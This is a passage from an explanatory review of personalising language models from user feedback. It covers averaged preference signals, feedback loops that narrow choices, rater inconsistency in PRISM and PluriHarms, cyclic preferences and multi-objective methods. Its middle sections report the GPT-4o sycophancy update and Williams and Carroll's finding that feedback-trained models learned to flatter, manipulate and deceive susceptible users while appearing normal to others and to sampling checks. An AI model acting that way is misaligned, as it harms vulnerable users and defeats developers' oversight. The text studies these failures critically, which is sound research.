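### Lasting preferences and passing corrections

A follow-up may also not reflect a person's usual taste. Someone might ask for a shorter email only because this recipient is busy. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) separates lasting preferences from one-off corrections by looking for changes that recur across conversations.

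A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers. For each conversation, UPSHIFT subtracts the numbers for the model's first answer from those for an answer it gave after feedback. It averages these differences over all the person's conversations. If someone asks once for a shorter email and many times for missing steps in a proof, the average should mostly reflect the requests for steps. When the person asks something new, UPSHIFT adds the average to the model's internal numbers as it writes, without retraining the model.

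Averaging helps most when one-off corrections are unrelated to each other. If they vary randomly, averaging over 60 conversations makes their influence nearly eight times smaller than in a single conversation (√60 ≈ 7.7), while a preference that appears in every one keeps its full strength.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles, with 60 conversations each. On new topics, a model playing the user preferred UPSHIFT's answers. The best version raised Qwen3-8B's rating from 1364 to 1605 on the Elo scale used in chess, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80% of the time.

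Much of that gain may not have been specific to the user. For five of the users, the researchers also tried averages taken from other people's conversations. With Qwen3-8B, a user's own average scored only 32 to 72 points higher than these, which corresponds to winning 55% to 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single average can't represent preferences that depend on the task, and that conflicting requests may cancel each other out.

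### How the choices can narrow

Training a model on a person's reactions to its own answers can gradually narrow the choices that person sees. They can react only to the answers the model produces, and training makes the next model produce more of the ones they liked.

Suppose a grieving user would most like a religious reply, would accept a warm secular one and dislikes blunt ones. The model initially writes these replies 4%, 48% and 48% of the time. In each round, the user makes ten requests and sees two independently written replies to each. The user chooses warm replies over blunt ones, and training makes warm replies five times as likely relative to everything else. If no religious reply has appeared so far, the next rounds look like this:

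| Round | Religious | Warm secular | Blunt | Chance of seeing a religious reply this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 48% | 48% | 56% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 82% | 16% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 96% | 4% | 6% |

The user has a 31% chance of never seeing a religious reply in the three rounds. By the end, the model almost never writes one, even though the user never rejected one. The model also seems to be improving, because it now writes mostly warm replies and the user keeps choosing them.

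These figures are invented, and the narrowing may be slower with other training methods. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai et al., 2025) proves that DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response never appears in the data. This won't hold exactly in a real network, because training on some responses also affects others. But even if the share of religious replies stayed at 4%, nothing in the data would raise it.

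Unlike a comparison, a follow-up message lets the user ask the model to mention prayer, and both RLHI and SDPO can learn from that request. But users who find the secular reply acceptable may never ask, and those who give up and leave send no follow-up.

Showing users a more diverse set of replies, for example through negatively correlated sampling, is a more dependable remedy. Suppose one request in each round instead shows four deliberately varied replies, and 60% of these sets include a religious one. This is the rate that the Community Alignment researchers found for traditional responses. The user's chance of missing religious replies in all three rounds then falls from 31% to 6% or less. These replies can still come from the current version of the model being trained, although it would rarely write them without special instructions.

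Developers can also combine the two kinds of data in training. Pan and colleagues replaced some existing responses with on-policy ones, meaning responses from the model being trained. When the preferred responses were of high quality, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate against reference answers from 34.5% to 39.4%, and 20% did no better. However, the score on a truthfulness test fell by about 2 points. When the preferred responses were poor, the win rate rose by only about 2 points.

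Together with Zephyr's results, this suggests starting with varied responses and then moving towards the model's own answers. A collector could still use diverse sets for some later requests, to check for preferences that the usual answers don't reveal. But both studies used reward models in place of people, so neither shows what share of requests should use diverse sets when learning one person's taste.

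### Flattery in GPT-4o

Live feedback can also reward answers that people enjoy but that don't serve them well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a GPT-4o update released on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

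Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of its main reward signal. OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before its release. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups. Like the ratings, those tests relied on users' immediate reactions, so they were unlikely to catch a model that had become too good at winning approval.

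This was pooled feedback. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledged that a single default can't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Personalisation could let people who dislike flattery avoid it, as SDPO's simulated user did with filler praise. But it could also give more flattery to people who reward it, and the developer might hear fewer complaints because everyone else would see normal answers.

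### When a model treats susceptible users differently

Several months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and Carroll (2024) produced a version of this problem in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

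These models could use the conversation to tell users apart, even without personal profiles or instructions to personalise, and the ratings rewarded them for doing so. A persona or a stored record of someone's reactions might make susceptible people easier to identify.

Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are susceptible, a developer who checks conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users. Average ratings won't reveal the problem either, because the manipulated users give good ratings.

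Williams and Carroll worked with simulated users, so their results don't show how often this happens in deployed products. User ratings did contribute to harmful behaviour in the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI described a general change in the model, without evidence that it singled out susceptible people. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, argued that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

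OpenAI still says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It responded to the flattery by changing its training techniques and the model's standing instructions, and by adding safeguards for honesty. Jin and colleagues argue that written follow-ups contain more information than ratings do, and they use reward models to filter out harmful feedback. This filtering is only as safe as the reward model, and Williams and Carroll are cautious about similar remedies, including further safety training and using language models to screen outputs.

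The developers of the newer methods acknowledge the risk too. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over time and that SDPO can't by itself distinguish harmless from harmful feedback. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's follow-up, so that the model interprets the follow-up in light of them. Wang and colleagues say that developers shouldn't unconditionally satisfy a preference for flattery or unwarranted confidence, even if doing so improves win rates. Neither team tested its method on users who reward manipulation.

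Collectors could also ask some users to rate an answer again a week later, once they have acted on the advice. A user who enjoyed hearing that their plan was brilliant may rate the answer differently after trying the plan. If the later rating is much lower, the first was a poor training signal, even though it accurately recorded how the user felt at the time.

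## When one person's answers contradict each other: repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

People sometimes rate the same answer differently even when they haven't tried any advice in between. In their position paper *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (also titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for such cases. They argue that developers should check whether raters' answers express preferences at all before combining them or tailoring a model to each rater.

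Participants in the PRISM dataset scored chatbot responses on a slider from 1 to 100. For the *PluriHarms* dataset (2026), 100 people in the United States scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

### How often the scores disagree

The researchers used a program to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning, on a scale where identical prompts score 1. They selected pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and that had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two ratings were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

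The 15-point cut-off was chosen because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's scores. If those differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, a cut-off of one standard deviation flags 32% of pairs, however careful the raters are. The percentages of pairs flagged are therefore less informative than the size of the differences and the content of the pairs.

The PRISM figures are also hard to reconcile. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 20% of pairs were inconsistent overall, but that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. The two figures probably come from different sets of pairs. An appendix covers a much larger set of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, and 54.9% of those are inconsistent, close to the median rater's figure. The paper also gives an average gap of 23.7 points across all candidate pairs, which is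 too large for the smaller set. The 136 inconsistent pairs in the smaller set differ by 34 points on average, so even if the other 547 all differed by just under 15, the overall average would be below 19.

The larger set may consist of pairs of responses to the same opening prompt, in which case it may not measure contradictions. Up to four models answered each opening prompt in PRISM, and the totals Kirk and colleagues report for conversations and responses imply about 42,000 to 44,000 such pairs, close to the size of the larger set. A 15-point gap within one of these pairs usually means only that someone liked one model's answer better than another's.

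Some of the 136 pairs in the smaller set have the same problem. The prompts were identical in all but one pair, but the responses were identical in only 65, and someone can reasonably give different scores to different responses.

The 240 inconsistent pairs in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts, which nearly all the raters scored. In four of the seven, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful, for instance because it asked for more graphic cruelty to an animal. The 240 include 106 cases in which a rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. The paper also reports a stricter count of 78 strong inconsistencies, or 12% of the 673. In 47 of these, the scores for two equivalent prompts were more than 30 points apart, and in the other 31 the rater scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher.

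### Forty-four exact repeats

To rule out differences in content, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 of 136 PRISM pairs in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. The scores still differed by 15 to 90 points, 35 on average. The researchers then classified each case, partly by whether the response was clearly good or bad, whether reasonable criteria for judging it could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it.

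| Diagnosis | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | Leave the ratings out or give them less weight |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Ask more carefully |
| Measurement error | 4 | A response that only repeats the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
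| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A response agreeing that anyone who leads an insurrection isn't a good person, rated 63 and 85 | Keep, since the view may settle with more thought |

The diagnosis depended largely on the type of content. All 18 cases about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges went into the first category, along with seven of the eight factual ones. None of the 18 cases about opinions, values, or creative and other tasks did. The researchers treat this pattern as support for their categories, but the support is weak because they used the type of content to make the diagnosis.

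Some of the classifications could easily have been different. One person asked for a short story about chicken and dumplings, got advice on planning a cookbook, and rated that response 100 once and 50 another time. The researchers classified this as a constructed preference because the advice might be either a helpful guess at what the person needed or a failure to follow instructions. But the rater may have given the 100 without reading the response, which would make the contradiction a measurement error. The researchers acknowledge that other people might classify borderline cases differently and that nobody can directly observe what a rater was thinking.

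Some of the repeats may also come from a single occasion. After the opening turn, PRISM showed participants two responses from the same model, so two identical ones could appear side by side. Someone who sees the same text twice may rate one copy lower just to choose between them. When the ratings do come from different conversations, the same words can follow very different exchanges. One participant thanked the model for its helpful advice and rated its "You're welcome" reply 100 in one case and 50 in another. If those were two conversations, the scores may reflect how good the advice was in each.

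The 44 cases also don't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for having a gap of at least 15 points. One person can also contribute several cases. For example, the three ratings of the "Hello" exchange make three pairs, with gaps of 40, 50 and 90 points. An easy improvement may be to leave out greetings and other small talk when collecting ratings, which would have removed 18 of the 44 cases.

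### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The first two diagnoses come from research on surveys and decision-making, which Ghafouri and colleagues summarise. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse found that on many policy issues, many people's survey answers barely predicted their answers to the same questions months later. Converse called such answers non-attitudes, since the people giving them seemed to have no stable opinion to report. Later researchers suggested that people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

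Other studies found that a person's answer can depend on how the researcher asks for it. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an example in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of winning $10 and another a 20% chance of winning $50. A person may choose the first bet when offered both, yet put a higher price on the second. Even if the person answers carefully both times, no single ranking of the bets fits both answers. Similarly, someone might pick the brief chatbot response in a comparison but give the detailed one a higher score on a slider. Anyone who converts slider scores into comparisons assumes that this doesn't happen.

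Slovic argued more broadly in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often don't have a complete ranking in their heads and work out a preference when someone asks. The political scientist John Zaller described how this might happen in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his account, people hold a mixture of considerations on an issue and answer using whichever ones come to mind. The rater who scored the answer about Kanye West 87 and then 54 may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

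### A weak preference can look like no preference

Suppose that rater had three reasons to like the neutral answer and one to dislike it, and went by whichever came to mind first. They would approve of it 75% of the time. If someone asked them twice, they would give different verdicts 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25).

The Bradley-Terry model predicts the same pattern for someone choosing between two responses with fixed scores that differ by 1.1. A collector who sees only the answers can't distinguish a person who constructs a judgement each time from a person with a weak but stable preference. The distinction may not matter for training as long as the mixture of considerations stays the same, because the reward model should give the favoured response a slightly higher score in both cases.

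The formal version of the framework in Ghafouri and colleagues' paper assumes that a person prefers one response, prefers the other or has no preference, and that anyone with a preference will give the same answer nearly every time. A rater who weakly prefers A and chooses it 75% of the time therefore looks unreliable, even though those choices contain useful information.

It takes a lot of data to tell such a person from someone with no preferences at all, who would change their answer 50% of the time. If all of the person's preferences were this weak, a collector would have to repeat about 100 different pairs to have an 80% chance of telling the difference.

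A person's ratings may also change without changing their choices. Suppose someone scores two responses 87 and 60 one day and 54 and 27 the next. Both scores fell by 33 points, but the person would choose the same response each time. A change from 52 to 48 would fall below the 15-point threshold but could reverse a choice if the other response scored 50. For comparisons, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend counting any repeat in which the person's choice reverses. Their slider results don't show how often choices would reverse.

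Ratings also contain real information about individuals. *PluriHarms* found that models tailored to each rater predicted harm scores significantly better than models of the consensus. That would be impossible if the scores were only noise, though a person who is predictable on most questions can still answer others at random.

### When the wording changes the answer

Random variation averages out over enough answers, but wording can shift many answers in the same direction. The three pairs of equivalent prompts in PluriHarms show how large this effect might be. One pair asks how to run a nuclear reactor past its safety limits, another how to find weaknesses in an app, and the third about the education of people who run the bank Goldman Sachs.

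| Prompts | Average score, first version | Average score, second version | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | 80 | 65 | 24% |
| App weaknesses | 48 | 49 | 22% |
| Goldman Sachs | 6 | 6 | 5% |

One rater scored the first version of the reactor request 100 and the second version 0. The two versions are essentially the same request in different technical language, so Ghafouri and colleagues treat gaps above 30 points as evidence of constructed preferences.

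But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and raters may have noticed real differences. One version of the app request says that the weaknesses won't be exploited, while the other asks for detailed steps. The Goldman Sachs questions are about different facts, so they are equivalent only in that both are harmless. The 15-point fall in the reactor pair's average could come from the wording or from raters agreeing that the first request is worse.

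The researchers also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of reworded prompts. Two people (about 13%) changed a score by at least 15 points. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate, but the survey illustrates how a data collector could run the test deliberately.

Repeating a question in the same words can't reveal whether the answer depends on the wording. Suppose someone chooses the longer response when asked which is "more helpful" but the shorter one when asked which they would "rather receive". If the collector always uses the first wording, the answers will be consistent, but the model will learn to write longer responses than the person wants.

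### Leaving out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what would happen to harm judgements in PluriHarms if a developer left out inconsistent raters. They used a different measure of inconsistency here, which they designed to be comparable across raters and subjects. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / expected variance for random sets of the same rater's scores

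A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and lower ratios as a sign of more stable preferences.

They then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and checking whether most scored it above 50. They report that leaving out raters with high ratios reversed the majority's judgement on 18.6% of prompts. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the filter made the panels stricter.

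The ratio doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves, because a theme can include both innocent and dangerous requests. Someone who scores three ordinary questions about privacy at 10 and three requests to expose private data at 90 will have a high variance within the theme, even though the six scores are consistent. A rater who gives every privacy prompt 90 will have no variance and a higher average, so the link between low ratios and strict judgements may partly reflect how people use the scale.

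In the appendix, the researchers also tried the opposite filter. Keeping only the half with low ratios changed the majority on 17 prompts, while keeping only the half with high ratios changed it on 11. A developer who changes the members of a five-person panel is therefore likely to reverse some majorities, especially when the vote is close.

Developers can't easily screen for inconsistent raters in advance, since age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. Filtering them out is also a poor solution for personalisation, because a personal assistant still has to serve the person whose answers are inconsistent, whereas a developer using pooled data can rely on the other raters.

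### Treating inconsistency as unreliability

A common alternative is to keep every answer but trust some more than others. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, for cases where several raters disagree about the same pair of responses. They assume that each pair has one true result (A is preferred, B is preferred or they tie) and that each rater has their own error rates in reporting it.

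The true results and the error rates are both unknown, so their program estimates them in turn. It uses the current error rates to calculate the probability of each result for every pair, then uses those probabilities to update each rater's error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

Suppose two raters who are right 90% of the time choose A, and three who are right 60% of the time choose B. A simple majority favours B. If we ignore ties and start from even odds, the probability of these votes is 0.9² × 0.4³ = 0.052 when A is better and 0.1² × 0.6³ = 0.002 when B is. The program therefore calculates a 96% probability that A is better.

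The method also gives contested pairs less weight in training. Its agreement score, s, is 1 when all the raters who expressed a preference agree and 0 when their votes, weighted by reliability, split evenly. The pair's weight is ½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1), where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as s/λ grows, and λ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. If λ is 1 and the raters are equally reliable, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split gets 0.51. The weight never falls below a half, so disputed pairs still influence the model.

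Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical summary, which needn't be an objectively correct answer. But the method estimates raters' reliability mainly from how well they agree with one another. If one grieving user always chooses religious replies while the others choose secular ones, the method will treat that user's choices as errors, even though a personalised model should learn from them.

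A developer could instead estimate how consistent each person is with their own earlier answers. The version of the Bradley-Terry model that multiplies every score gap by a rater-specific number can do this, because raters who often change their answers get a smaller multiplier. This suits people whose answers vary randomly around one ranking, but not someone who strongly prefers warm responses at home and blunt ones at work. That person's two preferences cancel out and look like indifference, as opposing raters' preferences do in pooled data.

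Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a richer statistical model could represent many of these patterns. They object that adding noise to a single score hides the difference between an answer with no information and one that is informative only for a particular wording. Data collectors can't fix these two problems in the same way. Collecting more answers won't help someone form a view about "Hello", but recording where the question came up might explain why someone wanted a blunt reply.

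### Checking for contradictions in ten answers

A collector can investigate contradictions with several inexpensive checks. But a new user may give only ten answers, so each question used for checking leaves one fewer for learning about the user's other tastes.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost in a ten-answer quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a pair | Answers that vary by chance or over time | Whether a preference is weak or absent | One question |
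| Swap the order of the responses | A habit of picking the first one | Effects of wording | None beyond the repeat |
| Change the wording | Answers that depend on phrasing | Which wording reflects what the person wants | One question, plus the work of writing it |
| Allow "no preference" | Pairs the person doesn't care about | Slight leanings, and people who click it to save effort | No extra question, but possibly fewer choices |
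| Record the situation | Answers that change with the task or purpose | Anything the record leaves out | Fewer answers for each situation |
| Ask about the conflict | Slips, changes of mind and exceptions | Reasons that the person makes up | One question, if a conflict appears |

For large projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't remember their earlier answer. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a budget of $5,000. But they estimate that measuring one person's consistency reliably takes at least 15 to 20 repeated items, which is more than a ten-answer quiz contains. Such a quiz is also too short to put 20 items between repeats, so a collector would do better to repeat questions in a later session.

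Even a single repeat can make some explanations much less likely. Suppose a new user is equally likely to have a strong preference about a pair (choosing one response 95% of the time), a weak preference (73%) or none. If the user's second answer differs from the first, the chance of a strong preference falls from 33% to about 10%, while the chance of a weak preference rises to about 40% and of no preference to just over 50%. The collector now knows not to rely heavily on this answer but still can't tell whether the user has a weak preference or none.

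Combining checks requires fewer questions but makes a contradiction harder to interpret. If a collector repeats a pair with both the order and the wording changed, a different answer could come from either change or from chance. But if the collector keeps the order the same, someone who always clicks the response on the left will look consistent.

The collector can learn more from these repeats by pooling them across users. If 1,000 new users each answer one repeated question, the collector can estimate the share who change their answer to within about 3 percentage points. Randomly assigning some users a reworded repeat and others an exact one would show how much rewording adds to that share. The pooled rate shows how cautiously the system should treat each answer, but not which users are inconsistent. A 39% rate of change, for example, could mean that most people have weak preferences, or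 that about three-quarters have none and the rest have strong ones.

A "no preference" button needs no extra questions, and survey research suggests it could make a large difference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite evidence that answers shift dramatically when surveys add a "don't know" option. The system should store a "no preference" response as a tie, because if it discards the response, it may keep asking about something the person doesn't care about.

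Consistency checks can't detect an unusual interpretation that someone applies every time. If a rater always takes "helpful" to mean "brief", their repeated answers will agree. In pooled data, their ratings create a false disagreement with people who take the word to mean "thorough". In a personal model, the unusual interpretation may do little harm, because the model learns that this person wants brief answers. It causes problems when the system uses those answers to predict what similar users want, or when the person reads the word differently in another task.

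When two of a person's answers conflict, that person is often the best source of an explanation. The system can show both choices and ask whether one was a mistake, they have changed their mind, both responses are fine, or the answer depends on the situation. It shouldn't treat the explanation as certain, since people may construct reasons as easily as preferences, but it can test it. If someone says they wanted the blunt reply because they were at work, the system can record both choices with the situation each was made in, then check the explanation the next time the person asks for help at work.

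## Conflicting wishes as several objectives: Personalized Soups and multi-objective reinforcement learning

A person can also contradict themselves while answering every question carefully and by the same rule. Suppose someone judges responses by their warmth, accuracy and brevity, and three responses score as follows:

| Response | Warmth | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
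| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

From any two of these, the person chooses the one that wins on more criteria. X beats Y on warmth and brevity, Y beats Z on warmth and accuracy, and Z beats X on accuracy and brevity. These choices form a cycle, so no ranking can reproduce them. Repeating the questions wouldn't reveal a problem, because the person would give the same answers every time.

One person's criteria can produce cyclic preferences in the same way that three camps of voters can, although Liu and colleagues assumed that individuals can't have such preferences.

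### What a single score does with a cycle

The score gaps between X and Y, Y and Z, and Z and X always add up to zero. If the data contains each pair equally often, the average Bradley-Terry penalty is lowest when all three gaps are zero. The reward model then gives X, Y and Z the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, as if the person had no preferences.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the actual choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. An uneven sample can therefore turn a cycle into a ranking. If a person chooses response X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, and the collector asks about X and Y twice as often as about the other pairs, X ends up 0.84 points above Y, with Z halfway between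 them. The reward model then ranks them X, Z, Y, which contradicts two of the person's three choices.

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) gives an exact test of whether a single score can fit a person's choices: the log odds of the choices must add up to zero around every cycle. If someone chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each 73% of the time, the log odds add up to about 3, so no single score fits.

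Xing found a cyclic pattern in Chatbot Arena votes that was larger than chance would produce. Because many people cast these votes, the pattern doesn't show that any one voter had cyclic preferences. Xing also suggests that such patterns may arise because people notice the differences between some responses but miss others, such as a subtle mistake in a fluent answer. This uneven attention can produce a cyclic pattern even in someone who would rank the responses consistently after careful study. In one of Xing's examples, people choose the better response more often than not in every pair, yet the fitted scores rank a worse response above a better one.

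### Kenneth May's marriage partners

The classic evidence that one person's preferences can form a cycle comes from the mathematician Kenneth May. In *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), he asked 62 college students to choose between pairs of hypothetical marriage partners, presenting the pairs at different times.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
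|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Counting criteria again makes X beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat X. Seventeen students (27%) chose in this cycle, and none in the opposite one. Another 21 ranked the partners by intelligence, 12 ranked them by looks, and the remaining 12 gave other consistent rankings.

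Random variation is a poor explanation for the 17 cycles. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with fixed scores is equally likely to produce a cycle in either direction, because the log odds around the cycle cancel out. If the students answered independently, the chance that the 17 cycles would all go the same way is about 1 in 65,000.

May designed the partners to produce a cycle, so the 27% isn't an estimate of how often people have cyclic preferences about chatbot responses. Nearly three-quarters of the students gave a consistent ranking even with these partners.

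### When the record omits the context

Someone whose ranking depends on the situation can also look inconsistent if the data doesn't record the situation. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the day of the week, the rater's identity or the criterion the rater was using.

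They prove that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another candidate. (The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for each rival ranked below them.) The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any response any score.

Suppose someone asks for advice at work 60% of the time and at home 40% of the time. At work, they rank a blunt response first, a warm one second and a gushing one last. At home, they rank the warm response first, the gushing one second and the blunt one last. If the data doesn't record the setting, the choices look like this:

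| Response | Chosen over blunt | Chosen over warm | Chosen over gushing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Warm | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Gushing | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The warm response gets the highest score, although the person chooses the blunt one over it 60% of the time. If the collector had left out the gushing response, the blunt one would have scored highest. Adding a response that this person never ranks first therefore changes what the model learns to write. If the data does record the setting, the reward model can learn both rankings.

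For data without this information, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each response. They tested this on a dataset that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, without labels to show the reward model which was which. The method detected the hidden context and gave more uncertain scores where the two goals conflicted. With personal data, a collector could use this uncertainty to decide where to ask about the situation, though it wouldn't reveal what the situation was.

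### Separate scores for separate objectives

Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives each response a vector, or list, of separate scores, one per objective, so X keeps its 3, 1 and 2. Researchers used the approach for problems such as managing water supplies and controlling wind farms before applying it to language models.

To pick a response, a system still needs a rule for combining the scores. The usual rule is linear scalarisation, or taking a weighted sum. PReF does this too, but it finds its features in people's choices, whereas here someone names the objectives beforehand. The weights are normally zero or more and add up to 1. For someone with weights of 0.5 for warmth, 0.3 for accuracy and 0.2 for brevity, X scores 2.2, Y scores 2.1 and Z scores 1.7.

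In reinforcement learning, training produces a policy, which is the model's way of choosing what to write. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy has an average score at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. If all the weights are positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum of average scores is Pareto-optimal, because any policy that improved one objective without harming another would have a higher sum. Different weights can therefore give different users different Pareto-optimal policies.

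A weighted sum ranks X, Y and Z, so it doesn't reproduce the cycle between them. The ranking replaces the person's habit of counting criteria and lets the system choose a response, but the person might choose a different one.

### Personalized Soups

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, treated the personalisation of language models as a multi-objective problem. They defined three dimensions, each with two opposing preferences:

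| Dimension | One preference | The opposite preference |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Easy for an elementary school student to understand | Understandable only to a PhD student in the field |
| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with all the background |
| Style | Friendly, witty and humorous | Unfriendly |

A user picks one preference from each dimension, which gives eight combinations. The method works as follows:

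1. A language model, Tulu 30B, writes pairs of responses to 10,000 prompts, with instructions to follow one of the six preferences.
2. GPT-4 chooses the response in each pair that better satisfies that preference.
3. A reward model learns from these choices. It also learns to score responses written for the preference above neutral ones, and neutral ones above responses that go against it.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a separate copy of a smaller model, Tulu 7B, for each preference.
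5. When a user picks a combination, the program averages the parameters of the three matching models.

If a parameter is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the three models, its value in the merged model is the average, 0.5, or a weighted average if the user's preferences have unequal weights. The merged model then writes the responses.

Personalized Soups compares merging with Prompted-MORL (multi-objective reinforcement learning), which trains a single model on all eight combinations, stating the combination in the prompt and averaging the three rewards. This training has to cover every combination, so ten dimensions would mean 1,024 combinations, whereas merging would need only 20 models. Merging also lets a developer add a preference by training one more model.

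The researchers tested the methods on 50 open-ended prompts with all eight combinations. GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers compared responses on each dimension separately, and the response that won on more dimensions won the comparison. Each figure below is a method's average win rate against the other five, excluding ties.

| Method | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0% | 42.4% |
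| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Original model, told the preferences | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Trained to imitate preferred responses | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Personalized Soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |

Personalized Soups beat the original model given the preferences in its prompt, winning 55% of comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge and 62.5% with people as judges. The evidence that merging is better than training one model on every combination, as Prompted-MORL does, is mixed. Personalized Soups won 53% of comparisons against Prompted-MORL when GPT-4 judged, but Prompted-MORL won 56% when people judged.

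The evaluation counts criteria in the same way as the person choosing between X, Y and Z, so three methods could have formed a cycle in which each beat one and lost to another, but neither set of results contains one. The researchers also assigned the preferences, so the study measures how well responses matched a given combination, not whether people who chose that combination themselves would like the responses.

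The main change for data collection is that most labels no longer have to come from the user. People with different tastes can often agree on which of two responses is more concise, even if only one of them wants concise responses. Raters or a language model can therefore label responses on each criterion, while each user supplies only a choice of objectives or a set of weights. However, each pair of responses needs three labels if there are three criteria. Raters may also disagree about a single criterion, since a response that one person finds witty may irritate another.

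### A response that no weights select

Suppose the panicking speaker could receive any of three responses:

| Response | Practical advice | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| A detailed plan | 9 | 1 |
| Pure comfort | 1 | 9 |
| A few tips and a kind word | 4 | 4 |

Someone who needs both advice and reassurance would choose the tips with a kind word, but no choice of weights gives this response the highest score. If advice has weight w, the plan scores 1 + 8w, pure comfort scores 9 − 8w and the tips with a kind word score 4. The first two scores add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more.

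Moderate weights don't help, because any weight above 0.5 on advice selects the plan. Moving a slider from 51% to 90% therefore changes nothing, while moving it from 51% to 49% switches to pure comfort. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) reports that Das and Dennis described a related problem in 1997, in which evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced trade-offs.

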